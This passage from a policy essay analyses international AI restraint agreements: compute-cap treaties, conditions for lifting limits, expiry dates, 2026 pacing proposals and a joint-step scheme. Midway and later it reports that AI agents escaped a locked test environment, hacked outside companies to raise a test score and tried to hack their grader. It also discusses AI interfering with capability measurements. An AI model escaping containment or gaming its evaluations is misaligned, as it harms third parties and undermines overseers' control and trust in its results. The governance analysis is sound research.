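Goldstein and Salib accept that each country would worry that the other was racing in secret. They answer that the two governments would only need to be confident that no other laboratory had a better model, and that building the best models probably takes large, conspicuous facilities. They cite New START, a treaty under which the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear forces until the checks broke down over the war in Ukraine.

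A joint laboratory could also make secret racing more effective. Staff from both countries would know the latest methods, so a government that copied them into a hidden programme would start at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib point out that a lead in AI may become more valuable as it grows. If so, a defector would need only a modest advantage at first. Joint control of the computing power would protect against this better than trust among the staff, but only if neither country had enough chips elsewhere to continue alone.

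The politics are also discouraging. According to the 2026 Carnegie article, a grand bargain that would broadly end US-China competition in AI is neither realistic nor desirable. In July 2026, China launched its own international organization for AI cooperation, which Euronews describes as an alternative to a Western-led effort to slow down.

### The risk of arming a future defector

Everything the leader shares could help a rival that later defects. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to prevent their enforcement. On this view, China would collect American discoveries and continue its own programme.

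The leader can share its discoveries in instalments and, if it catches the laggard cheating, withhold all later ones without a court's permission. This is a stronger safeguard than a trade agreement offers, but it works only while the laggard still expects to receive something valuable. Near a threshold, one last discovery may be worth more than everything the leader would otherwise have shared.

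Stafford and Trager reply that the laggard's strength helps make the pact work. Because the leader passes on one old discovery for each new one, a laggard that began two steps behind is still two steps behind if it defects years later. A weaker laggard would be less dangerous, but the leader would then have no reason to keep its side of the bargain. The reply is less convincing for dangers that depend on what a country can do rather than on who is ahead. A country that has received ten discoveries may be able to build a new weapon with them even if its rival has twelve.

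A pact can hold even when cheating is hidden. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret and hide the results until it uses them. The leader finds out only if an accident reveals the programme. For some parameter values, the laggard would cheat, so the leader never agrees to share. But if transformative AI is a long way off, or accidents are likely or harmful, secret research can do the laggard more harm than good, and the pact then holds without inspections.

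The leader might cheat too, by hiding its discoveries. In another extension, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader promises to share one discovery at fixed intervals. This pact can also hold, but an unlucky leader may run out of discoveries to share, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or hiding them. The pact then collapses although nobody has cheated, as in the price wars in Green and Porter's cartel model.

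Stafford and Trager concede that real agreements would often need some ability to detect large-scale cheating. They add that a pact that suits two governments may not suit everyone else, and that for the most dangerous technologies, a complete ban on some research may be better than sharing it. The case for sharing is therefore strongest when most of the danger comes from the race, rather than from technology that would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

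## A proposed treaty with fixed compute caps, and when the caps would rise

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed proposal for a rigid limit on AI. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group, published it in November 2025. It includes a draft treaty of 15 articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI systems. The coalition would build up to the halt in stages, starting with declarations and exchanges of information.

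### What the treaty would forbid

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only methods on an agreed list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medicine |
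| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training for a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody can tell in advance how much training produces a dangerous model. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing power as the cap allows, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. People could still use those models but not retrain them on a large scale. The treaty would therefore give up much of the American lead, which might make it easier for China to accept.

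The draft treaty would also restrict research, since a compute cap alone would not stop progress. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the cap would achieve as much as a run 243 times larger would have at the start. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved about as much computing power as two years of ordinary progress. The restrictions cover research on general training methods, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

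A technical body would run the treaty from day to day, and its director could change a cap immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could also veto a lasting increase. This makes the caps easier to tighten in an emergency than to loosen, which Scher and colleagues count as protection against short-term pressure to relax them.

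### Finding and stopping violators

Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the cap, so a hidden cluster of that size would be of little use. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

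Research is harder to monitor. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so following many of them may be feasible. But they concede that a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to notice than a large project.

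A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. But every member of an executive council must consent to that decision, and the council's first members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, or a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. Refusing consent would still look suspicious, and both countries would keep using their own intelligence services.

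The draft also allows any party with credible evidence of a dangerous project to take "protective actions", and the other parties promise not to retaliate. These actions would normally come after sanctions and diplomacy, and could include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The parties would thus enforce the treaty against one another, and their threats might deter a small state. But the United States and China could not bomb each other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so between those two the agreement would still be largely self-enforcing.

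A state that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A state that wanted to race would be more likely to expel the inspectors and keep the chips. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the cap in about three hours and a hundred times the cap in 12 days. They acknowledge that leaving chips intact makes a breakout faster. Destroying the chips and the factories could make a breakout take a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of AI systems already in use.

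### The case for stopping early

Scher and colleagues want to stop well before AI becomes dangerous because a dangerous model is hard to contain. Once one exists, the parties would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously help much with building superintelligence. Models have improved much since then, so a treaty signed now would probably have to control some uses from the start.

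Stopping early may also answer the cartel result. If the parties halt far from a capability threshold, a cheater has further to go and the others have longer to notice, so the high-temptation period may never arrive. This works only if the ban on research works, because better methods would otherwise bring the threshold closer even while everybody keeps to the cap.

The halt has no end date because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short. A short pause would be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, as some people hope, but Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough and that any that are good enough may be too dangerous to rely on.

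The discussion accompanying the treaty lists conditions for lifting the restrictions. Besides the alignment record and misuse controls mentioned earlier, they include a single, internationally monitored development project and agreement among experts that alignment methods work on superintelligence. The treaty's articles contain none of these conditions, so in practice the halt would last until the American and Chinese governments both wanted to end it.

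### Controlling chips to make cheating less profitable

In a separate post, MIRI explains how a coalition could restrain countries that stay outside the treaty. Advanced AI chips depend on a handful of companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and three companies dominate the supply of memory. If China, the United States and its close allies all joined, outsiders would find it almost impossible to make competitive chips, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. They would also miss out on the coalition's computing clusters, which members could use.

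In the earlier example of two states, full restraint held near a threshold once the gain from cheating was halved. These measures would halve it if they gave the other states a 50 percent chance of stopping a cheater's project before it achieved anything. The coalition might well have that chance against a country with few chips. It would have a much smaller chance against the United States or China, which would keep large clusters on their own territory. MIRI accepts that a state may cheat if it thinks it can finish before anyone stops it, and that other states with chips may then join the race.

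Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could each install switches that would permanently shut down the other's clusters, or require chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either measure would reduce what the two main parties could gain by cheating. But the switches would also be weapons, and each government would worry that the other might use them in a crisis unrelated to AI.

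### Finke's conditions for raising a cap

Finke starts from a similar compute cap and asks what should cause it to rise. None of the existing treaties Finke surveyed, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Paris climate agreement, has specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly provide ways for a dissatisfied state to leave.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, ranked in order of importance as accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. An accurate condition is met only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies try hard to satisfy it on paper. A condition preserves sovereignty if it leaves states a way out when they change their minds about AI. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. A condition has precedent if earlier treaties used something similar successfully. The table gives the ratings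 for the first three criteria.

| What raises the cap or ends the agreement | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stated in advance | Medium | Low | High |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High |
| A state's withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low |
| A period without AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| The creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High |
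| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI. It is the most accurate condition for raising a cap but is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments that had raised a cap after the first result would have done so too early.

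If raising the cap depended on the record of incidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. A good record with today's models is also weak evidence about the safety of much stronger ones.

Nobody can yet write a satisfactory condition, so Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

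The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement starts building a data centre that would put it level with the leaders. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a signatory would need to be free of its obligations within that time. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Finke's disagreement with the MIRI draft over withdrawal is therefore partly about whether the coalition can keep chips away from outsiders.

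A state that wants to race could exploit Finke's plan by rejecting both the proposed conditions and the extension, which would leave it free after five years. The MIRI draft instead favors the more cautious government, which can keep the cap in place indefinitely by refusing to raise it. The other government might then see cheating as its only option.

### When danger and temptation rise together

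Both proposals would raise limits when AI development has become safer. The cartel result implies lowering the required restraint when cheating has become more tempting, so the two rules can require opposite changes to the limits.

Suppose three years into a halt, a researcher discovers a training method that needs a tenth of the computing power, and the news gets out. Runs at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP can now produce models that come close to automating AI research, while alignment has barely improved. The danger has increased, so a rule based on safety would lower the cap to 10²³ FLOP to keep models roughly as capable as before. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body's director could do this the same day.

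But the discovery has also increased what a country could gain from a secret training run. After such a rise in temptation, the two states in the earlier example could sustain only 0.44 of full restraint. A rule based on temptation would therefore raise the cap after the same discovery that lowered it under the safety rule.

Each response has a serious drawback. A higher cap would let both countries openly train models that they do not know how to control. A lower cap would require both to give up more just when each has the most to gain by cheating. The lower cap could still hold if the danger led both governments, not just one, to value restraint much more.

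The two rules agree when safety research succeeds. If the new method instead made powerful models reliably safe, the safety rule would raise the cap. The temptation rule would raise it too, because restraint would be worth less to both states and a cheater would have less to fear from its own model. The rules conflict when capabilities advance faster than safety, which is the situation an AI treaty is meant to deal with.

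The parties could reduce the conflict by having a rise in temptation trigger more frequent inspections or a shared advance, rather than a higher cap for everyone. The inspections would cut what a cheater could gain, and a shared advance could too. The MIRI draft already lets the technical body approve supervised training runs above the cap for purposes it considers safe. Extending that exception to a joint run at the frontier would remove much of the reason to race in secret, though the joint model might itself be dangerous.

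### Limits that end on a date

Fixed dates are common in treaties, though they respond to neither danger nor temptation. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) found that most agreements in a random sample of 234 international agreements were meant to end after a set time. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) reports that 70 percent of the sample let a party withdraw and 19 percent had an escape clause. Only 13 agreements had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no limit on duration. In the same book, *The Continent of International Law*, the share with an end date is over 80 percent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones.

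A short term can make a promise easier to believe. In 1962, coffee-exporting countries had to divide an export quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, but African producers expected to grow and would not accept that. All of them could accept fixed shares for a few years, so they signed a temporary agreement and later renegotiated it. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in 1962 to 30.8 percent in 1983. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) finds that states choose limited durations more often when they are unsure how an agreement will turn out, and AI is among the most uncertain subjects.

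This is better evidence about how governments write treaties than about which treaties would hold during an AI race. A coffee exporter that exceeds its quota in the final year does little lasting damage, but a state that exceeded its compute cap would keep any model it trained.

The last months are also when a cheater has the least to lose, as with Nilssen's two firms in the period they knew would be their last. Suppose renewal would bring cooperation worth 4 and cheating in an ordinary period gains 2. Then both states will comply in the final period only if each thinks renewal is at least 50 percent likely.

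Research on treaty exit supports the MIRI draft's notice period over the one in Finke's plan. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites Koremenos's finding that treaties with enforcement problems tend to have longer notice periods. An AI agreement would have severe enforcement problems, but Finke's four-month notice period is only at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

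### The expiry dates in the Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal and the United Nations resolution that endorsed it contained a long series of expiry dates.

| Provision | Due to end |
|---|---|
| UN restrictions on Iran's arms trade | 2020 |
| UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme | 2023 |
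| A fast procedure for restoring UN sanctions | October 2025 |
| A limit of about 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium | 2026 |
| Limits on the purity of enriched uranium (3.67 percent) and the stockpile (300 kg) | 2031 |
| Monitoring of Iran's uranium ore concentrate | 2041 |

Iran promised never to build a nuclear weapon, but critics, including Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that it only had to wait for the limits on its nuclear program to expire. President Obama conceded that after about 13 years Iran might need almost no time to produce enough material for a bomb, compared with about a year during the first decade. Supporters replied that some inspections would continue, and that without a deal there would be no such limits.

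President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. He called its expiry dates unacceptable and also objected that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. European governments had spent months trying to negotiate an addition that would satisfy him. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year and then exceeded them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, not far from the roughly 90 percent that weapons usually require.

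Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. In late August, Britain, France and Germany started the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, seven weeks before they would have lost the power to use it. The sanctions returned in September. On 18 October 2025, the day the UN resolution was due to expire, Iran declared that the deal's restrictions had ended.

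The deal with Iran broke down long before the limits on enrichment were due to end, so nobody knows how Iran would have behaved afterwards. But the expiry dates made the deal less valuable to American critics, who expected Iran to keep the economic benefits after the restraints had gone, and they meant the Europeans had to use their main threat in 2025 or lose it. A change of president probably did more damage than the dates, as with the ABM Treaty, but the dates gave the new president an argument for leaving.

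Finke points out that AI developers who were confident an agreement would not be renewed could spend its last years preparing for it to end. The Iran deal had a similar weakness, because it allowed some research on advanced centrifuges that Iran could have installed in large numbers later. Under a simple compute cap, a company could legally build data centres, buy chips and improve its methods for five years, then begin an enormous training run on the day the cap expired. If methods kept improving at the recent rate, that run would benefit from both the 243-fold gain in efficiency and the new chips. AI could then cross a capability threshold suddenly, when no agreement was in force.

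To prevent this, the parties would have to restrict the preparations too, which Finke thinks would make the agreement harder to enforce. The MIRI draft would partly do this by banning research and allowing limits on how many AI chips the world produces each year. Finke also envisages raising the cap in small steps. That would reduce the reward for stockpiling, because no single date would free developers from the limit.

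## Proposals to limit the pace of AI progress

In 2026, leaders and employees of several AI companies proposed a speed limit for AI, which would let models keep improving, but slowly enough for safety research and governments to keep up. Their arguments are about safety, and none of them cites Rotemberg and Saloner or presents a speed limit as a way to keep an agreement from breaking down.

### A letter, two essays and a waiting period

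On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the effort as preparation in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The signatories said they wanted governments involved because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

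A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment. They hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

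This incident was one of two reasons that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave in September for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. The essay proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

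1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

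Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models they had then. With today's models, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed the essay within days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

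On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for the most advanced developers. These developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The government could also slow progress more directly, either by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or by blocking models whose safeguards have not kept up. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

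Anthropic also took some steps alone. In what Amodei calls an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. It has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

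### How much time these limits would buy

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has estimated the effect of the waiting periods. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the following median delays.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
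| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day one by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The 126-day estimate generously assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

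Anthropic's training delay has even less effect. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though this is probably a little too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the delayed run should start with better ones.

Amodei calls a delay of six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By delaying, Anthropic could well lose customers while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. The delay is probably most valuable as evidence that a leading company will accept a disadvantage before its rivals do.

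None of these measures comes close to the extra year or two in Amodei's September essay. A much stricter American law might, but Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A delay of a year or two could therefore use up the entire lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China.

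### Where the talks with China stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to slow it down. At a summit in Beijing in May, they decided to begin new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September they set up a formal dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology.

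In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened controls on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

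Shared test methods and a warning channel would be useful in a later agreement to limit AI, but both are still rudimentary. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### Why a speed limit is not a planned loosening

A speed limit is always looser than a halt, whereas Rotemberg and Saloner's remedy loosens the limit when the temptation to cheat rises. A fixed waiting period instead becomes more demanding as AI begins to speed up its own development.

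Suppose each new model makes research go twice as fast as the one before. Early on, a company's current model gives no speed-up, so waiting 60 days to use the next one loses the company 60 days' worth of unaided research. Later, its current model makes research five times faster and the next one would make it ten times faster. The same wait then loses the company 300 days' worth of unaided research, so it would gain five times as much by breaking the same rule.

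The proposals would make this effect stronger. Amodei's agency could lengthen the wait but would presumably not shorten it just because a rival was close. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a similar wait that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90, since problems in more capable models can take longer to find. Lengthening the wait is sensible for safety but is the opposite of what the cartel result implies.

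In the earlier example of two states, cheating was four times as tempting near a capability threshold as in an ordinary period. If the length of the wait measures restraint, a fixed wait fails near a threshold whether it is 90 days or 10, because a shorter wait reduces the value of cooperation as well as the temptation to cheat. If the wait is 90 days in ordinary periods, the two states could sustain a wait of at most 40 days near a threshold.

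The temptation to cheat matters less among American companies because Amodei proposes a law, which the government could enforce by blocking a company's models. But no government can enforce a waiting period on both the United States and China. Even a purely American law might not last if Congress thought China was about to catch up.

### A joint step at a capability threshold

A joint step would loosen the limit for both countries when the temptation to cheat is highest. The hypothetical version in the table combines parts of the 2026 proposals with invented numbers. It assumes that the two countries normally train no model much stronger than the best ones already in use and wait 60 days before using any new model for AI research.

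| Stage | What happens | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Every three months, evaluators measure how much AI speeds up research at each leading laboratory. A threefold speed-up in either country starts the joint step. | The measurement is wrong, or a laboratory manipulates it |
| Notice (7 days) | The laboratory registers its model, and both governments learn the result | The laboratory hides a stronger model |
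| Outside tests (30 days) | A joint team looks for dangerous behaviour and can cancel the step | The team misses a danger, or leaks research methods |
| Bounded step (60 days) | Each country trains one model, and stops at an agreed amount of computing power or an agreed test score, whichever comes first | The step is too small to remove the temptation, or too large to be safe |
| Waiting period (60 days) | Both countries test their new models for safety but do not use them for AI research | One country uses its model in secret |
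| Return to the ordinary limits | The limits apply again, starting from the new level | Neither country can undo the step |

Loosening an AI restraint agreement lets countries advance together to a shared limit, so a country that breaks away gains only the progress it makes beyond that limit. The leading country may object because the shared limit lets its rival catch up.

In November, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how far AI had automated research inside Anthropic. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, wants outside groups to make more such measurements and to track how companies divide their computing power, as the technical foundation for a pause.

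The registration comes from annawang's plan, in which a developer would send an auditor a short code calculated from the model's exact contents. The code would identify the model without revealing how it works, and would prevent the developer from passing the tests with one model and then using another.

Anthropic already hosts evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. It would be much harder to persuade an American laboratory to host a team that China trusts, or a Chinese laboratory to host one that the United States trusts, because the evaluators would see research that each country wants to keep secret.

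A training run could overshoot the agreed ceiling by producing a more capable model than anyone expected. The country should report the model at once, store it securely, and use it only for safety tests until its rival has reached the ceiling. Harsh penalties for honest reports would encourage countries to hide such models. The agreement could also borrow an exception from annawang that lets the auditor release one named model early to deal with a specific emergency, such as a harmful model that is already causing damage.

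The agreement needs a penalty for secretly using a new model during the waiting period. Suppose research in both countries already runs at three times its unaided speed, and the new model would double that. A country that secretly uses the model for 20 days gains a lead that would take its rival 20 days to make up. If the agreement requires the cheater to stop all research on stronger models for two days for each day of secret use, the resulting 40-day stop puts it behind its rival.

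But if the evaluators take the full 60 days to find out, the lead is three times as large and the required stop is 120 days. A country that far ahead might refuse to stop, and its rival could only respond by ending the agreement.

**False triggers.** Suppose a threshold is near in one period out of five, as in the earlier example, and the measurement is right 90 percent of the time. Over 100 periods, it would detect 18 of the 20 real thresholds and give 8 false alarms. The parties would therefore take 26 joint steps, and 8 of them, almost a third, would be unnecessary.

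Requiring two independent measurements to agree would reduce the false alarms to about one, but it would increase the number of real thresholds missed from two to about four. Missing a threshold could be worse than a false alarm, because the full limit would stay in place while one country privately knew how much it could gain by cheating. The AI might also interfere with the measurement. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to hack the system that graded them.

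If a false alarm leads the countries to loosen the limit, they cannot fully reverse the step, because researchers will still know how to build a model after their country deletes it. A few false alarms would leave both countries much closer to the real threshold than if they had kept to the original limit. They could reduce this danger by loosening the limit in two stages and repeating the measurement before the second.

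Confining a model that exceeds the agreed capability ceiling is not fully reliable, as OpenAI's escaped agents demonstrated. The two countries would therefore need to set the ceiling well below the level at which they expect a model to become uncontrollable, even though a lower ceiling gives each country more to gain by breaking the agreement.

The whole procedure takes about five months after the measurement, which may be too long because Jurkovic's median estimate for the arrival of superintelligence, without a slowdown, is perhaps early 2028. The countries would also have to choose the measurement and train the evaluators before a threshold was near. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same argument about pacing in general, that governments and companies will be too late if they wait to lay the groundwork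 until they need it.

### Whether to loosen when the danger is greatest

Even if every stage worked, both countries would be advancing AI just as it was becoming most dangerous. A cartel that loosens its terms loses only profit, but an unsafe AI model could harm everyone, including people in countries that never signed the agreement. Restraint may therefore be most valuable when countries are most tempted to abandon it.

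AI that builds its own successors is a plausible example. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's fear that rare faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next. Amodei calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and concludes that companies should slow down during it.

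Supporters of a joint step can reply that if the parties would break the full limit near the threshold anyway, insisting on it leads to an open race, which is more dangerous than a limited advance under inspection.

The strength of this reply depends on how likely the full limit is to hold and how much safer a joint step is than a race. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe near the threshold is 15 percent in an open race, as Roussel and colleagues assume, and 1 percent if the full limit holds, which is an invented figure. If the joint step is certain to hold, the two policies compare as follows.

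| Chance of a catastrophe in the joint step | The full limit is safer if its chance of holding is above |
|---|---|
| 4% | 79% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 15% | 0% |

If the joint step is much safer than a race, the full limit is the better choice only when it is quite likely to hold. If the step is as dangerous as a race, the full limit is better however small its chance of holding, because loosening it gains nothing. The joint step is also less attractive if it might itself break down. With a 4 percent danger and a one in five chance of collapse into a race, the full limit is the better choice if its chance of holding is above 63 percent, rather than the 79 percent in the first row.

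Nobody knows these probabilities, and experts disagree widely about the danger. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Someone who shares Christiano's view would probably put a joint step near the bottom of the table, where there is no longer a case for loosening the terms.

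Loosening the terms when the temptation to cheat is highest gives a country a reason to exaggerate how close it is to leaving. Exaggeration is less likely to work if the parties loosen the terms together only after a measurement, rather than when a government complains.

### Critics who want a halt, and critics who want no limits

Häggström rejects Amodei's approach as far too slow to avert disaster. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. He calculates that waiting 14 days for each generation of models would delay humans' loss of control by 84 days, assuming it is six generations away. The AI Futures Project's model produces even shorter delays because it accounts for research that continues during each wait.

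Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do, and objects that Anthropic will not adopt the 60-to-90-day wait alone. Mowshowitz makes the related complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's hoped-for "Race to the Top" also pulls its rivals towards superintelligence, and considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate (Mowshowitz, 2026).

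A company that stops alone has no agreement to enforce, so its rivals lose nothing by continuing. It can still change their behaviour if it convinces them or their governments that the danger is real. The AI Futures Project's plan includes this kind of persuasion. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. The group's wider proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

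If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, the plan's fallback is for the United States to resume development as slowly as it can without losing. Even these supporters of a halt would loosen it in response to a rival. But they would do so only after an agreement had failed, so the fallback would not help keep one together.

Other critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. One academic told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, and that Elon Musk in particular would never agree to one. Musk publicly backed Amodei's September essay, but that is much easier than delaying a model. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that slowing the frontier protects the companies already there. That is a fair concern about any rule that holds back companies trying to catch up, but the proposed waiting period would mostly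 delay the leaders.

A few critics oppose any pause in AI progress. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Wolajacy thinks a pause would probably turn into a long stagnation, because AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart.

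If wolajacy is right, a halt could be as hard to undo as a joint step. wolajacy's argument is much weaker against a short wait that lets training continue. Parekh reports that Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading when the company announced its 14-day wait and training delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that small limits deter investors.
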